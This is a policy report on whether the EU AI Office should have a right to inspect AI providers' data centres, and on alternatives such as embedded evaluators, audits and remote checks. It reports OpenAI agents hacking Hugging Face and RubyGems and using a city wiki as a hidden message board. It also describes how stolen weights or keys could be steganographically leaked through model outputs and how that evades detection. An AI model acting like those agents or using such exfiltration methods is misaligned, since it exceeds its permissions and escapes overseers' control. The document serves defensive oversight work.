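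Some of these methods are meant to find secret data centres and would not help much with stolen weights. The largest sites use as much electricity as a medium-sized city, so a satellite can detect their buildings and heat, but it cannot detect a portable drive with a copy of the weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that in the early 1970s, after the Soviet Union had objected to inspections, the superpowers agreed to rely on satellites and other remote observation to check their arms agreements. Remote observation cannot replace inspections in the same way for checking the security of weights.

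Methods for monitoring a known site are more useful. Cameras in a server hall could show whether anyone tampers with the chips or other monitoring equipment. They would keep recording after the inspectors leave, which partly answers the objection that visits are short. But someone the regulator trusts would have to install them and check that they cover the right doors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear plants match the designs their operators have declared. Inspectors could do the same at a data centre by comparing the doors, cable ducts and loading bays with the plans. The best time would be during construction, before walls and floors hide the cables. Companies are still building many of the American sites, and a design fault is cheaper to correct before the servers arrive.

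Inspectors on site may also learn more than they need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recommends limiting inspections to the largest clusters and designing them to protect trade secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the five-level approach from weights to research secrets, lists 44 ways to steal these secrets and warns that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to reveal some of them. Inspectors can check doors and cables without seeing researchers' screens, but they will find it harder to avoid secrets when they question engineers about access to the weights.

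Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical methods of verification are not yet feasible, and that physical inspection can often take their place. They mainly have states in mind, but add that the approaches could also apply to regulating companies. If they are right, visits will become less important as technology gets better at proving the same facts from a distance.

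### What remote proof might replace

Inspectors would need to open fewer servers if attestation could establish the identity of every chip that holds weights and what it is running. The work on the level 5 standard leaves open whether chips that meet the hardware requirements will be available in time, and whether companies can prove what a chip is calculating during ordinary training and use.

Limits on outgoing data are simpler and already in use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends capping how much data can leave the protected systems, and reports that Anthropic does this. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 200 days to send out a two-terabyte file. The paper also recommends allowing messages out only in reply to incoming requests, and checking the identity of users with special access. An expert with remote access could examine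 all these rules, but none of them stops someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive.

A model must send out answers to be useful, so even a strict cap on outgoing data leaves a way to smuggle out the weights. A thief who controls the server could hide small pieces of the weights in the model's answers, for example by choosing between two almost equally likely words. To detect this, a second computer can repeat the calculation with the same random numbers and check whether the answer matches. The match is never perfect, because chips round numbers slightly differently, and a careful thief can hide data in those differences.

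*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a method of this kind on four models. The method quickly caught every simulated thief who did not know the random numbers. Some thieves who knew them escaped detection for at least 250 answers by sending only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a word or part of a word).

At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need about 530 trillion tokens to send out a two-terabyte model, which would take 146 years if the server produced ten billion tokens a day. But a 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, the length of a few long answers. If the server could read the key that protects the stored weights, an employee could leak it while an accomplice carried an encrypted disk out of the building. The remote check would probably miss the key, so preventing the theft would depend on controlling who can get to the disks.

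Better remote methods could therefore take over much of the work on software and some of the work on hardware, but not the search for unregistered servers.

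## Should the AI Office have an on-site power, and what could replace it?

A right to enter model providers' premises would let the AI Office check physical security in Europe, but not at the US data centres that probably hold most unreleased models. Two American laboratories have voluntarily let in outside evaluators, but mainly to study how models behave rather than whether someone could steal the weights. The best replacement would probably be an independent examiner whom the provider pays and the AI Office approves.

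### Demands after the summer of 2026

An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July, and Cornelißen lists two more incidents that became public in September. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, and had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that he wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. This is a call for more enforcement rather than for new powers. The Commission's spokesman, Regnier, also pointed to the existing powers in September and said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".

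Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something similar in September.

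All of them wanted closer scrutiny of AI companies, but through invited evaluators or the Commission's existing powers. The arguments about a right of entry for EU officials are therefore this report's own analysis, except where a named person or organisation has made a related point.

### The case for a right of entry

The AI Act obliges providers to protect physical infrastructure, but the AI Office's only evidence of that protection is what the provider sends it. Apollo argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, which partly supports a physical check. Apollo is mainly concerned with how companies monitor their AI agents, but its argument applies at least as well to theft.

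EU law already allows entry in comparable cases. The ECB sends inspectors into banks without suspecting them of wrongdoing, and the AI Office may enter a company's offices to investigate why its chatbot doesn't label generated images. The theft of a model that could help someone build a weapon is surely no less serious. So it is hard to argue that entry is too intrusive for AI companies, but this doesn't prove that entry would work well against theft.

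The possibility of a visit may also lead companies to answer written questions more honestly. Suppose a company with a turnover of 40 billion euros has described its server halls too favourably, and making the description true would cost 50 million. The maximum fine for a misleading answer is 1.2 billion. If the company thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most 12 million, which is less than the cost of the work. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent, the expected fine could reach 120 million, and doing the work would be cheaper. Real fines tend to be well below the maximum, so the chance of detection might have to be higher still.

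Some evidence for this effect comes from taxation. In an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, which Henrik Kleven and colleagues published in 2011, letters threatening an audit led people to declare more of the income that only they could report. The letters made no difference to income that employers and banks had already reported, because people hardly cheated on it. AI companies may respond differently from taxpayers, but the second result suggests that the AI Office might gain as much from a power to demand badge records directly from the cloud company as from threatening to visit.

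### The case against

The main weakness of an on-site power is that EU officials could check the European copies of some released models, but not the American sites where companies train and store their next ones.

An on-site power would also put a heavier burden on European companies. Inspectors could visit Mistral's data centre near Paris whenever the law allowed, while its American competitors' main sites stayed closed to them. Each inspection would take a modest amount of staff time. If 20 employees each spent two weeks on it, the total would be roughly one person's working year. The greater risk is that companies would keep their most sensitive work outside the EU to avoid inspections. The AI Office could reduce the unfairness by demanding comparable evidence from foreign providers, such as a report by an independent examiner who had visited their sites.

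Companies would also worry about trade secrets. Anthropic recently raised this concern when a committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version of a report on how much AI speeds up the company's research. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* because the missing passages could help other developers, but accepted that withholding them made the report harder for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material, but not a reason to keep it from the committee.

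Byrne's argument would be even stronger for a regulator, because the AI Act binds the Commission to confidentiality. But a duty of confidentiality doesn't protect against hackers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. They did not get any secret weights this way, but the theft shows that attackers target examiners.

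This is a good reason to limit what inspectors take away, but a poor reason to prefer the AI Office's existing powers. An official who reads an access log at the provider's office and leaves it there creates less risk than an expert who connects to the provider's servers from Brussels.

American officials already object to EU rules on technology companies and would probably object to inspections too. The EU could answer that the power applies only within its borders, but American companies own many of the sites that inspectors would want to see.

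### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's powers began in August (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). These are probably much the same people as the 40 safety staff that Agence Europe had counted. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph adds that the Office must also take on more AI systems under the same 2026 amendment that gave it the right to inspect them.

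If five people spent four weeks at a provider, the short end of the ECB's range, and another eight weeks preparing and writing the report, each inspection would take 60 person-weeks. Ten inspections a year would take about 14 full-time staff, which is nearly two-fifths of the present unit but less than a tenth of a staff of 160. Routine inspections are therefore unrealistic now but would be feasible if the Office grew as Pour Demain recommends. The Office could already carry out one or two a year.

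The present staff may also lack the right skills, since someone who can test whether a model will help design a pathogen doesn't necessarily know how to find a recording device on a network cable. The Office could borrow engineers from national cybersecurity authorities or from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The agency therefore already works with the leading laboratories, though this work doesn't extend to inspecting their buildings.

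### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it shows the unpublished material to outsiders who can report their conclusions. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, though it can require some redactions.

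Anthropic likened METR's team to the examiners whom American bank supervisors station inside large banks. The comparison is fair with respect to access, because METR's people are there every day and can notice things that a visitor would miss. But a bank examiner works for an authority that the bank did not choose and cannot send away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that it has close social ties to people in AI companies. METR itself discloses such ties.

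Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, and he goes too far in answering his own question with a flat no. METR can publish findings that embarrass Anthropic, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organization does not accept payment for its risk assessments. But he is right about authority, which a regulator should care about most.

The report that the Commons committee wanted shows how redaction can limit what readers are able to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot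 judge whether it supports the conclusions.

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments. Those could include protecting model weights, which Anthropic promised to do by signing the Code of Practice. But METR's report was about the speed of research, and METR specialises in evaluating AI rather than inspecting buildings. To check the server halls, it would need to hire other experts and visit data centres that mostly belong to other companies.

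Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the firm will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended, but the listed tasks do not include weight security. Each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars in this field over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better.

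### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them in unusual detail.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves each team member, decides on every request for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

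Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people spend four months at OpenAI. They may not publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. This would seriously restrict a check on weight security. An engineer's remark that colleagues share passwords is the kind of evidence an inspector looks for, and the sharing may be hard to prove in any other way.

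Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms are still better than in June, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish a post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo says OpenAI may now ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

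The first assessments at OpenAI cover alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and safeguards during training and internal use. Apollo will look for attempts by models to evade OpenAI's controls. This is relevant to one of the Commission's questions from August, which was how a laboratory would stop an AI from stealing a model. None of the announced projects examines how OpenAI would stop a person from stealing one.

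### Government institutes and Illinois auditors

A government institute is more independent of the company than an evaluator the company has picked, but it may still need the company's agreement to test a model. The minister Chris Elmore wrote on 3 December that Britain's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Three months earlier, Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute, according to Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Both reports can be true, because the institute could test leading models without testing every one. The EU therefore could not count on British tests being available when it needed them.

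An American government institute could visit a data centre in Texas without foreign officials having to operate on American soil. Christoph notes that the United States, Britain and the EU all belong to an international network of institutes that is developing common evaluation methods. Its members could in principle agree on how to inspect the security of model weights and share the results. But the network's work so far concerns evaluation methods and documentation, and the American government would have to be willing to report on American companies to Brussels.

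The table compares the arrangements operating in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | What the examiner may see | Who may edit the published report | Is weight security covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what an employee sees | METR writes it, Anthropic can require redactions | Possibly, but not in the November report |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic, which also pays | Roughly what an employee sees | No common standard yet | Not among the announced tasks |
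| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | What OpenAI agrees to for each project | The assessors write it, OpenAI can ask for redactions | Not among the announced tasks |
| British AI Security Institute | The British government, if the company cooperates | Models before release | Presumably the British government | Not by testing a model |

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law resembles California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish a safety framework, including how they protect unreleased weights. An audit against such a framework should cover weight security, and the auditor could visit American data centres without diplomatic difficulty.

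The developer will presumably hire the auditor. It also writes the framework, so an auditor may confirm that the developer follows a weak framework. The EU will have no say in who the auditor is or what the audit covers, so it could use the report as evidence but should not treat it as a certificate that the developer complies with Article 55.

### Could the AI Office get the unedited reports?

When a published report is redacted, the AI Office can still ask the provider for the complete version under Article 91 if it needs the information to assess compliance with the Act. The provider risks a fine for refusing. This puts the Office in a much better position than the Commons committee.

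Anthropic could hardly argue that an audit of who can enter its server halls has little to do with any duty in the Act, though it might argue that about the speed of its research. The Office could request the full reports on OpenAI's projects that go to the safety committee, and it could make the same kind of request for an Illinois audit.

But the Office can only request reports that exist, and even an unredacted report won't help if no examiner has looked at the doors. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. The Office could partly address this by telling providers which questions it would like an outside examiner to answer.

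### Commitments and a stronger Code

The quickest formal route is Article 93(3), which lets the Commission make a provider's commitments binding. Christoph compares it to competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Competition settlements, and merger approvals in particular, often involve a monitoring trustee. The company proposes and pays the trustee, but the Commission must approve the choice and receives the trustee's reports.

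A provider could offer the same arrangement for its weights. For example, it might agree to let a security engineer approved by the AI Office visit its Texas data centre twice a year without notice, open servers at random and send the Office an unedited report. The engineer could also organise a test attack. Because the engineer would be a private contractor working with the owner's permission, these visits would raise fewer problems under international law than visits by EU officials. The provider would have to secure the same access for the engineer in its contracts with cloud companies.

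Article 93(3) only covers commitments that address a systemic risk at Union level, and a provider has little reason to offer them unless it fears something worse, such as a restriction on its model. The consequences of breaking a commitment are also unclear. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure that the Commission has requested, but does not expressly mention commitments. The Commission would probably have to reopen the case or prove a breach of Article 55.

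A revised Code of Practice could reach more companies by requiring every signatory to have a yearly security review, including a site visit, by an outside reviewer the AI Office accepts. This would need no new law, but a company that disliked the change could refuse to sign, as Meta did with the current Code.

### Amending the Act

Only an amendment can give officials a right of entry. The legislators could copy Article 75a into the chapter on models, but they would have to change several things for it to work well against theft:

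- Premises: the power should cover any place where the provider keeps weights, including a cloud company's data centre. The DSA's phrase "or of another person" would achieve this.
- Grounds: the Office should be able to make routine visits without prior suspicion, as the ECB does.
- Copies: inspectors should be free to copy logs and settings, but not weights.
- Penalties: daily payments, which the Office can already impose in AI-system cases, should apply to providers that refuse entry.
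- Sites abroad: a provider that keeps weights outside the EU should have to supply a report by an approved examiner. If it doesn't, the Office should be able to treat the security of the site as unproven.

The last change would matter most because it is the only one that deals with American data centres. It would also address much of the complaint about unfairness to European companies. A stricter version would make consent to visits a condition of market access, as the EU does for foreign clearing houses, but the United States would resist it far more.

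The EU can legislate quickly when it faces a deadline. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it became law the following July because legislators wanted to postpone the high-risk rules before they took effect in August. An inspection power would have no similar deadline. The original AI Act took more than three years to become law.

### The review due in 2028

Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028. The Commission must examine whether the Office has sufficient powers for its tasks and whether to strengthen its enforcement powers and increase its resources, then report to the Parliament and the Council. In a wider review of the Act due a year later, the Commission will also consider whether the EU needs a separate AI agency.

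The Commission can propose a right of entry before the review, after it, or not at all. If it waits for the review and negotiations then take two years, the power would arrive in the second half of 2030. The first Illinois audits may come too late to inform the review, since they only start in 2028.

The AI Office's own cases will probably be the best evidence of whether it needs a right of entry. It could record each time it cannot check a provider's claim about a building, as overseers under DORA must for sites abroad. If documents and remote access had settled nearly every doubt after two years, the case for entry would be weak. Many unchecked claims about sites in the EU would support a right of entry. If most of the claims concerned American sites, the record would be a better argument for approved examiners.
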